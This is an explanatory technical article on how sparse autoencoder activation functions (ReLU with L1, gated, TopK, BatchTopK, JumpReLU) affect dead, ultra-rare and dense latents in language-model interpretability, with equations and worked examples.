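# How activation functions affect dead and always-on latents in sparse autoencoders

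## Sparse autoencoders and how often their latents fire

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use sparse autoencoders mainly to study language models. Ideally, each latent switches on only for some narrow, recognisable kind of text. In trained dictionaries, however, some latents never switch on, and a few are on for a tenth of all text or far more. The number of latents in each group depends partly on the activation function, the rule that decides which latents switch on for a given input.

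### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. This vector, x, is called the activation and has length n. Researchers usually record x in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, or at the output of one of the model's sub-layers.

The individual entries of x are hard to interpret on their own. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to Korean text, English dialogue, academic citations and HTTP requests. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This remains a hypothesis for large language models,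 as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They add that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions in two steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent, the pre-activation π. The activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

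$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x))$$

The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that remain, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here M is the number of latents, called the width, and d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, a column of W_dec. Some versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding, but b_enc can absorb the subtraction, so the equations keep the same form. M is normally much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of autoencoders that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, has widths from about 16,000 to about a million. Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues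 prefer "latents", to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from the concepts that the language model may or may not contain.

Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write it in a general form that covers most designs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Designs that directly fix the number of active latents don't need this second term. The last term is optional, and developers add it to fix specific problems, such as dead latents or parameters that get no useful gradient from the other two terms.

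One measure of reconstruction fidelity is the squared error. The other is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x as the model runs.

### Why only a few latents should be active

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and width, a lower L0 normally means a worse reconstruction. Researchers accept this loss in exchange for sparsity.

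One reason for requiring sparsity is that the encoder has to recover M coefficients from only n numbers. In the widest of the Anthropic dictionaries, that is 256 unknowns for every known, and without some further condition a vast number of combinations would reproduce x equally well. If only a few coefficients can be non-zero, the problem may have a single answer. Researchers in signal processing have studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing. Finding an exact solution is computationally very hard, so the encoder, which makes a single pass, can only approximate it.

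The other reason is that a person who wants to know what the model represents at some token can read through twenty or a hundred active latents, but not a hundred thousand. Each latent is also more likely to represent one thing if it is off most of the time.

Sparsity is a means of finding structure in activations, but it doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will find any. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a limiting case in which an infinitely wide dictionary could spread its latents so densely through the space that it needs only one to reproduce any given activation perfectly. This dictionary would have an L0 of 1 and zero error, but it would reveal no structure.

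### Five designs

Bricken and colleagues trained the earliest of the five designs in common use, which combines ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and the L1 penalty raises the training loss in proportion to the summed size of the active latents. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced gated autoencoders, which keep an L1 penalty but determine whether a latent fires separately from estimating how strongly it fires.

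TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to language models as large as GPT-4, keeps only the k largest latents on each token. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), makes the same selection across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which penalizes the number of active latents regardless of their size. All five produce sparse codes, but they differ in how many latents fire very frequently.

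### Firing frequency and its histogram

A latent fires on a token when f_i(x) is above zero. Its firing frequency, p_i, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density and used it as one of their main checks on whether a training run had gone well. They plotted the densities of all the latents in a dictionary as a histogram, with a logarithmic axis because the values range from close to 1 down to one in ten million or less.

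One of their histograms of firing frequency has two humps, a main one near 10⁻⁵ and another near 10⁻⁷. They inspected the latents informally and found that almost all of those in the main hump made sense to a reader, while almost none in the other did. They suspected that the lower-frequency group was an artifact of training. Such latents are ultra-rare, meaning that they do fire, but far less often than those in the main hump.

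The definition is relative, and no fixed number can replace it. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported replicating the work on another one-layer model. More than half of his latents formed a cluster below 10⁻⁴, and none were dead. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ worked for that dictionary, but in the Anthropic histogram the main hump would also have fallen below it. Some dictionaries have no such cluster. Gao and colleagues found a single hump for their TopK autoencoders, roughly a bell curve on the logarithmic axis.

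Dead latents never or almost never fire, but the exact cut-off varies widely. Gao and colleagues use the usual test, which counts a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use nearly the same cut-off, fewer than one firing per 10⁷ tokens. Bricken and colleagues waited for 12,500 training steps without a firing, or about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size of 8,192. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a window of one million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts the latents that never fire on its evaluation set. Barez and colleagues suggest a rate below 0.01% as a possible cut-off, but advise adapting it to the case. That is a thousand times looser than one in 10⁷ and would count many rare but working latents as dead.

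A shorter test window makes more latents appear dead, because a latent that rarely fires may stay silent by chance. If firings were independent, a latent with frequency p would stay silent through N tokens with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). A latent that fires once per million tokens on average would then have a 37% chance of appearing dead in a one-million-token test, and about a 0.005% chance in a ten-million-token test. Real firings cluster within documents, which makes long silences more likely than this. Dead counts from different papers are therefore comparable only when the windows are similar in length.

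Dense latents are at the other end of the histogram. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents with a firing frequency above 10%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same cut-off for very frequent latents, and also report a count at 1%. The densest latents are loosely called "always-on", but the name is only sometimes literally true. In autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Gao and colleagues found that several of the densest latents fired on roughly 20% to 40% of tokens. However, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on a medical model, reports a very small number that fired on almost every one of 500,000 sampled tokens.

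### What a dead latent costs

A dead latent uses memory and computation without contributing to the reconstruction. It has n encoder weights and n decoder weights, and a standard encoder still computes its pre-activation on every token. The effective size of a dictionary is therefore the number of live latents. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, so its nominal width overstates its effective size almost threefold. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and the reconstruction error was substantially worse.

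The share of dead latents depends heavily on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports shares from under 5% to over 95% across language, vision, protein and genomic models. The highest shares were outside language, and for every language model in the comparison the researchers could train a dictionary with no dead latents.

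### L0 as a budget

Dense latents have a different price, and a short calculation shows what it is. The number of latents active on one token is a sum of ones and zeros, with a one for each latent that fires:

$$\|f(x)\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > 0]$$

Averaging both sides over all tokens turns the left side into L0. On the right, the average of each one-or-zero term is the fraction of tokens on which that latent fires, which is p_i. So

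$$L0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{L0}{M}$$

L0 is the sum of all the firing frequencies, so the mean frequency is L0 divided by the width. This holds for any activation function and however strongly the latents are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) use this identity to describe L0 as a measure of the mean of the frequency histogram. The text-to-speech autoencoder keeps 32 of its 4,096 latents on each token, and its measured mean frequency is 32/4,096, or about 0.78%, as the identity predicts.

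In a larger dictionary, with M = 131,072 and L0 = 100, the mean frequency is 100/131,072, about 0.076%, or one firing in every 1,311 tokens. The typical latent fires less often than this because a few frequent latents raise the mean. If the histogram were a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the median would be about 0.005%, a fourteenth of the mean.

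Suppose one latent in this dictionary fires on half of all tokens. It uses 0.5 of the budget of 100, as much as 655 latents of average frequency. This is tolerable for a single latent, since it leaves 99.5 for the others and barely changes their mean frequency. But eighty such latents, or 0.06% of the dictionary, would use 40 of the 100. Even if they fired at the 10% cut-off, eighty latents would use 8.

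A reader who inspects the active latents on random tokens sees each latent in proportion to how often it fires. If eighty latents each fire half the time, about 40 of the 100 active latents on a typical token will come from that same group, even in unrelated texts. Latents that fire this often also tend to be the hardest to explain. Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires. Scores fell as frequency rose, at every level of sparsity they tried. Sun and colleagues also found dense latents hard to interpret from their activations alone, though they argue that many of them carry real signals from the model.

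An average interpretability score over the whole dictionary can hide uninterpretable latents that do most of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder with M latents, in which N uninterpretable ones, as many as the activation has dimensions, do all the reconstruction, while each of the remaining M − N fires on one particular pair of adjacent tokens. If M is much larger than N, nearly every latent has a clear meaning, so the average score is excellent. They therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

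## ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty

The oldest of the five designs applies a penalty of λ to each unit of latent activation, and L0 results from training rather than being set in advance. Because the penalty grows with how strongly a latent fires, it distorts the activations that remain nonzero. It also causes some latents to stop firing, and it may suppress the strongest and most frequent ones.

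### One bias with two jobs

With w_i for the encoder weights of latent i and b_i for its bias, the latent's ReLU activation and the training loss are

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

Because latent activations are never negative, their sum is their L1 norm. Researchers penalize this sum instead of L0, the number of active latents, because L0 provides no useful gradient for training. Lowering an activation from 3 to 2.9 leaves L0 unchanged but reduces the L1 penalty by 0.1λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient. The L1 penalty has the same constant slope, λ, for every active latent.

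Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could halve a latent's L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction.

A harder problem lies in the bias. If v is the direction of w_i and s its length, the activation is

$$f_i(x) = s \cdot \max(0,\; v \cdot x - t), \qquad t = -b_i/s$$

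The threshold t determines whether the latent fires, and it's also subtracted from the projection v · x to give the latent's strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the gated paper, gives an example of how these two roles conflict. Suppose a concept is present on half of all inputs. When it's present, the projection is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. When it's absent, overlapping directions from other concepts still produce normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

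With t = 0, the strengths are right, but the latent fires on half of the inputs where the concept is absent, which makes it active on 75% of all inputs. Raising t to 1 reduces the false positive rate to 16% and misses only 2% of the inputs where the concept is present, but it also subtracts 1 from every strength, so a typical value of 2 becomes 1. Doubling s corrects the average but also doubles the deviations from it, so a true strength of 1.5 becomes 1 and a true strength of 2.5 becomes 3.

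Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the example as an illustration and did not test it on real activations. They suspect that the same compromise explains why weak activations of real latents are often noisy. A small false activation adds very little to the L1 penalty, so training can leave the threshold low. Each small activation still counts as much as a large one towards L0 and the latent's firing frequency.

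### Shrinkage

The penalty lowers the strength of a latent even when its direction is perfect. Suppose the activation x has length m along that direction, and the latent outputs a. The squared error is (m − a)² and the penalty is λa, so training minimizes

$$(m - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The slope with respect to a is −2(m − a) + λ, which is zero at a = m − λ/2. If m is smaller than λ/2, the best output is zero:

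$$a^{*} = \max\left(0,\; m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ = 1 and m = 1, the latent outputs 1/2 even though a perfect reconstruction was available, an effect called shrinkage. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share. At λ = 0.2, a signal of 1 becomes 0.9, while a signal of 10 becomes 9.9. The penalty itself grows with the activation, from 0.18 for the weaker signal to 1.98 for the stronger one.

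Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a whole autoencoder with γ, the number by which its reconstructions must be divided to minimize the squared error. An unbiased autoencoder has γ = 1. On the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of about 10 had a γ of 0.77, and one with an L0 of 46 had a γ of 0.87. Raising λ both lowers L0 and increases shrinkage.

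Real dictionaries make this worse because their directions overlap. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) treats the ReLU encoder as a one-pass approximation to LASSO, a statistical method that uses an L1 penalty to fit data with few coefficients. When latents are strongly correlated, keeping the redundant ones off requires a large λ, which also shrinks those that remain. In the paper's tests on Pythia 70M, a small open research model, latents lost up to about 25% of their magnitude at an L0 near 22.

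In a toy network, shrinkage alone caused nearly all of L1's reconstruction error. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained L1 and TopK autoencoders on a network that packs 22 concepts into eight dimensions, then froze the set of active latents and refitted only their strengths. At about four active latents per input, refitting raised the L1 strengths by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of the reconstruction gap. It changed the TopK strengths by 0.05%.

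Correcting the strengths helps much less in a language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of ReLU autoencoders for a one-layer model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of gated autoencoders' advantage. They conclude that gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot provide. Bal's results offer some support for this. At that sparsity, the L1 dictionary had a close match for 77% of the 22 concepts, and the TopK dictionary had one for all of them.

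### The cost of a strong, frequent latent

Averaged over all tokens, latent i adds λp_iμ_i to the loss, where p_i is its firing frequency and μ_i is its mean strength when it fires. In the earlier example of a dictionary with an L0 of 100, latents fire on 0.076% of tokens on average. A latent with that frequency and a mean strength of 1 adds about 0.00076λ per token. One that fires on half of all tokens with a mean strength of 10 adds 5λ, over 6,500 times as much. If every firing added the same penalty regardless of strength, the ratio would be only 655.

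This illustrates a pressure against dense latents but doesn't establish that the pressure is what limits them. The benefit of a strong latent grows too, since in the one-dimensional case switching it on lowers the total loss by (m − λ/2)², which rises faster than the penalty. A strong and frequent latent can therefore lower the total loss substantially, despite its penalty, if nothing else can reproduce the same part of x. The penalty matters most when something else can reproduce that part with a smaller penalty. The decoder bias, for instance, can reproduce any constant part of the activation with no penalty.

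Direct evidence shows that an L1 penalty changes how an autoencoder divides a very strong signal among its latents. Many language models have massive activations, a few extremely large values that recur at particular positions. As a result, a single direction can hold most of the variance in the activations, up to 99.9% in the models that Delisle and Tan (2026) examined in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. One latent aligned with this direction can reproduce the signal, and so can several partly aligned latents if their other components cancel. TopK favors neither solution. The L1 penalty is larger for the partly aligned latents because each contributes only part of its strength to the signal, so their strengths must add up to a larger total.

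Delisle and Tan added an L1 term to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, then checked how many of the top 50 reappeared in a second training run. Adding L1 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per run, so L1 did not concentrate that direction in a single latent. Most of these partly aligned latents did now recur across runs. The experiment measures reproducibility, so it gives only indirect evidence about firing frequency.

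A test closer to the question appears in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. To cure shrinkage, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one that levels off:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i)$$

This penalty has a slope of A for a latent on the edge of firing, just like an L1 penalty. It levels off near A/B for strong activations, so increasing them further adds almost no penalty. At the same L0, these autoencoders reconstructed more of the model's behaviour than the L1 versions, often by a wide margin. They also had many more high-frequency latents, the densest of which fired more than 10% of the time, and were much harder to interpret.

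This is what the illustration would lead us to expect. But increasing the penalty did not eliminate the dense latents, and neither did varying both parameters over a wide range, so the simplest explanation, that they appeared only because the penalty on them had become too weak, fails. The team set the approach aside without an explanation. The result supports a link between dense latents and how heavily strong activations are penalized, but the mechanism is unknown.

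### Latents that never find a use

At the start of training, most decoder directions are random, and many contribute little to the reconstruction. For such a latent, m is close to zero, so the slope of the loss is positive whenever the latent fires, and each update makes it fire less. Once its pre-activation is negative on every input, the latent is dead, because ReLU has a slope of zero there and neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty can change its encoder any further. In Nanda's first attempts to replicate the Anthropic work, λ was too high and almost every latent died.

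The L1 penalty can kill latents, but a higher λ does not always kill more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained three ReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 7B at the same learning rate. At the end of training, 99.6% of the latents were alive with λ at 7 × 10⁻⁵, 88% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and only 3% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers saw little pattern to which runs went wrong and described latent death as unpredictable.

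Some latents in early dictionaries fired so rarely that they were nearly dead. They formed the ultra-rare cluster, the second hump in the Anthropic histogram. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda examined this cluster in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about 60% of which belonged to it. These latents mattered little to reconstruction, and their encoder directions were nearly identical. For 97.5% of them, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average, where 1 means identical. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. Their decoder directions, however, had almost nothing in common.

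A second run with a different random seed produced nearly the same shared direction, with a similarity of 0.96. Nanda thought this hinted that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but he could not find a meaning for it. When he forced the encoder to stay perpendicular to this direction, a new cluster formed around another one. He also reported a bug that let the decoder norms drift from 1, which may have affected the results.

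Templeton, Batson and Henighan reported in Anthropic's February notes that latents in the cluster have almost all of their encoder weight on a small number of the model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents weight these neurons in the same way but also have weight on other neurons. They hypothesize that the ultra-rare latents never learned a useful decoder direction, and that training suppressed each one every time it fired until its weights on all the informative neurons had disappeared.

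The shared direction is then a side effect of the encoder's design. The early Anthropic autoencoders subtracted the decoder bias from x before encoding, which gave each weakly active neuron a steady non-zero input. With weights of the right sign, a latent can turn this input into an extra negative bias, so any update that lowers the latent's activation both lowers its real bias and enlarges these weights. This would also explain why Nanda's two runs agreed, since the same neurons are weakly active whatever the random seed. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty had simply killed the latents in the cluster before they learned a useful direction.

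A reader commenting on Nanda's post had similarly proposed that the ultra-rare latents were still dying. An encoder changes only when its latent fires, so a latent's decline slows as it gets rarer. The reader predicted that such latents would keep getting rarer as long as training continued. Bricken and colleagues had indeed found that longer training killed more of them. Nanda's own run is harder to reconcile with this account, because after about 1.6 billion tokens his ultra-rare latents started to fire more often, with their frequencies rising from below 10⁻⁵ to between about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. He was re-initializing the rarest latents at regular intervals, which complicates the comparison, and nobody in the discussion explained the rise.

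### Weighting the penalty by decoder norm

By April 2024 Anthropic had changed the penalty itself. In that month's issue of *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues let the decoder directions take any length and multiplied each activation by the length of its direction:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The product f_i‖d_i‖ is the size of latent i's contribution to the reconstruction. Halving f_i and doubling d_i leaves the product unchanged, so such rescaling can't lower a penalty on it, even with no constraint on the length of d_i. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

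Under the new recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, by the usual test of not activating over 10 million tokens. The team no longer needed to revive dead latents with resampling or ghost gradients, and dictionaries of several million latents trained without problems. With the older recipe, large dictionaries often had many dead or near-duplicate latents.

Conerly and colleagues believed that the new penalty was their most important change, but they did not test every change separately. Two other changes are directly relevant to how latents die. λ rose from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gave latents some time to find a useful direction before the full penalty applied. Each latent's encoder direction also started equal to its decoder direction. The gated autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead* independently suggest that the penalty matters,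 because they needed resampling with the ordinary L1 penalty but not after the switch to the new one.

*Aligned Training* (2026) suggests that the starting directions also matter. It treats shrinkage and a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions as separate faults. One existing remedy for shrinkage, p-annealing, gradually changes the penalty during training so that it depends less on an activation's size and more on whether it is nonzero. On Pythia 160M, p-annealing left about 27% of latents dead. Adding a method that corrects the mismatch reduced this to nearly zero at every level of sparsity.

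The weighted penalty still shrinks activations, and Conerly and colleagues list shrinkage among the problems left to solve. The penalty also still controls L0 only indirectly, through its coefficient λ. In a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 lowered L0 from 82 to 33 to 9. But in some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30% while changing the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% each. Dictionaries with nearly the same training loss can therefore have quite different firing frequencies.

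### Separating the gate from the magnitude

The gated design removes the conflict between the bias's two jobs by giving each its own path, a gate for firing and a magnitude path for strength:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad f(x) = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}})$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so a latent's magnitude counts only if its gate is open. Two full encoder matrices would add many parameters, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues have both paths share one direction per latent. Row i of W_mag is row i of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive factor, e^{r_i}. The design then needs only 2M more parameters than a ReLU autoencoder. Untying the two matrices completely gave slightly worse results.

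The gate is a step from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient. The loss works around this with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(f(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate pre-activations but not to the magnitudes. On its own, this penalty would push the gates shut, so the third term, an auxiliary loss, requires the gate pre-activations to reconstruct x as well. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't influence the dictionary. Performance dropped when the researchers unfroze the decoder. Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

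In the one-dimensional calculation, the penalty and the auxiliary loss together give the gate the same minimum as before, m − λ/2, so it opens only when m exceeds λ/2. The magnitude path has no penalty and can output the full m, so L1 still determines which latents are active but no longer reduces their output.

Once the two paths share a direction, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a different activation function. For one latent, the gate is open when w_gate · x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying by e^r and adding b_mag to both sides turns this into a condition on the magnitude pre-activation:

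$$w_{\text{mag}} \cdot x + b_{\text{mag}} \;>\; \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r}\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

A JumpReLU latent outputs its pre-activation unchanged when it is above θ, and outputs zero when it is below. In the earlier example, the latent can have a threshold of 1 and still measure strength from 0, which removes most of the false positives without distorting the remaining activations.

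Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B, and gave the ReLU versions 50% more latents to equalize training compute. In typical settings, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction, and their γ was close to 1. Human raters found the latents of both designs about equally interpretable. The researchers concede that pruning the many weakly active latents of the ReLU versions after training might close part of the gap in L0.

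Gating doesn't reliably prevent dead latents. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, over 96% of gated latents were alive in most runs. At the output of the feed-forward sub-layer at layer 27, the figure was between 3% and 7% in every run. For ReLU autoencoders at that same site, it was under 2%.

### What is left of L1's pressure on dense latents

The gate's penalty still grows with both how often a latent's gate opens and how large its pre-activation is when it does. Training can't easily reduce this penalty by shrinking the gate values and letting the factor e^r restore the output, because the auxiliary loss trains those gate values to reconstruct x without that factor. So the penalty on strong, frequent latents illustrated above remains in the gated design, even though the output no longer shrinks.

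The frequencies on Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this. *Jumping Ahead* reports that gated autoencoders have fewer latents with frequencies above 10% than TopK or JumpReLU ones, though not always fewer above 1%. But L1 on the gate is a weaker constraint than L1 on the output, at least for a dominant signal. In Delisle and Tan's comparison of eight models, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents recurred across runs with ReLU and L1, while the share with gated autoencoders ranged from 11% on GPT-2 to 99% on Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because the decoder learns only from the unpenalized reconstruction error, so nothing in its training favours a single aligned latent.

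After training, a gated autoencoder with shared directions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU autoencoder, so the shape of the activation function can't explain why one has fewer dense latents than the other. The difference must come from training. The L1 penalty is the obvious candidate, but the auxiliary term in the gated loss and the approximate gradient JumpReLU uses to learn its thresholds could also be responsible.

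## TopK and BatchTopK: keeping a fixed number of latents

TopK autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty. The researcher picks a number k, and on each token the activation function keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. L0 is therefore k from the first training step, and there is no λ to tune. Gao and colleagues took the rule from the k-sparse autoencoders that Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013. With 32,768 latents, their TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones at the same L0, and about as well as gated ones. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens. Neither method limits how often an individual latent fires.

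### Selection by rank

The TopK encoder and its training loss are

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

In practice, researchers add AuxK, a small extra term that revives dead latents. Apart from that, reconstruction error is the whole loss.

Take a dictionary of five latents with k = 2, and suppose the encoder computes these pre-activations on two tokens:

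| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Token B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

On token A, latents 1 and 3 fire, with strengths 3.1 and 2.2. On token B, latents 1 and 4 fire, with strengths 0.9 and 0.7. Latent 4 is off at 1.9 on token A and on at 0.7 on token B because only its rank among the latents matters. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a paper on the reliability of TopK latents, notes that a latent can switch off because other latents outrank it, even if the evidence for it remains. Gao and colleagues describe TopK without an encoder bias as a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents pass. In the example, the threshold lies between 1.9 and 2.2 on token A and between 0.3 and 0.7 on token B.

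Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the surviving values so that none is negative. This makes almost no difference to training, since the k largest values are nearly always positive. In a forum discussion of the paper, they added that the largest value TopK discards is almost always well above zero too. TopK therefore switches off many latents that a plain ReLU would leave on.

TopK seems to remove some spurious firings. The OpenAI team explained latents with short token patterns, then measured what share of each latent's firings the patterns predicted. At the same width and a similar L0, the patterns predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

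### What an always-on latent costs

For a latent in the top k, the slope of the loss with respect to its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = -2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The slope reaches zero when no error remains along the latent's decoder direction d_i. Without an L1 penalty adding λ to this slope, the strengths should not shrink. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then refitting the strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones, which agrees with Bal's result in a toy network.

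The slope depends only on the current token, not on how often latent i fires elsewhere. A given error therefore produces the same gradient for a latent that fires on every token as for one that fires once in a million. With L1, a latent's total penalty grows with how often it fires, but TopK has no equivalent.

An always-on latent does take up one of the k places on every token. In the example, latent 1 fires on both tokens, leaving one place for the other four latents. Whether this hurts reconstruction depends on which latent it keeps out. Suppose that the decoder directions are at right angles and have length 1, and that each positive pre-activation equals the true size of x along its direction. Keeping a latent with strength a then lowers the squared error by a². On token A, latent 1 lowers the error by 9.61, while the strongest latent outside the top two, latent 4, would lower it by 3.61.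 On token B, the reductions are 0.81 for latent 1 and 0.09 for the strongest latent outside the top two. Keeping latent 1 gives the lower error on both tokens, so training doesn't push it to fire less often.

Dense latents can take up only a small part of the budget. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found four recurring dense latents that fired on about 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens. Together they account for 1.25 active latents on an average token, or about 4% of the budget when k is 32. The two densest track how early or late a token comes in the text. The researchers thought TopK was probably cutting off the weaker activations of both, so that they fired less often than they otherwise would. TopK can therefore reduce how often a dense latent fires, but only on tokens where its activation is weak compared with the others.

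### Dense solutions when k is large

If k is large enough, an autoencoder can use the same k latents on every token. It could learn the k directions along which the activations vary most, much as principal component analysis does. When activations have 768 dimensions and k is 32, a fixed set of latents leaves errors in the other 736 dimensions, and choosing a different 32 latents for each token works far better. If k is 512, the fixed set misses only the 256 dimensions with the least variance, so choosing different latents for each token helps much less.

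A latent can't be negative, but this doesn't rule out such a solution. The latent could stay on for every token by outputting its coefficient plus a constant large enough to keep the sum positive, and the decoder bias could subtract the constant.

Gao and colleagues looked for solutions of this kind in autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. For each dictionary, they averaged the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents and divided by L0. All the frequencies in a dictionary add up to L0, so this ratio can't exceed 1/768, and it reaches that value only if no other latent ever fires. At k = 512, the 768 latents would then fire on two-thirds of tokens on average.

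They found many dense latents in some configurations, starting at around k = 256 (a third of the dimension) and especially at k = 512 (two-thirds). A dictionary of 2,048 latents with k = 256 seemed intermediate.

The interpretation of this result depends on the dictionary's width. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, the mean firing frequency is 25%, so every latent would exceed the 10% cut-off for dense latents if they all fired equally often. With 32,768 latents and the same k, the mean is only 1.6%, so a large group of dense latents would reflect how training had distributed the firings.

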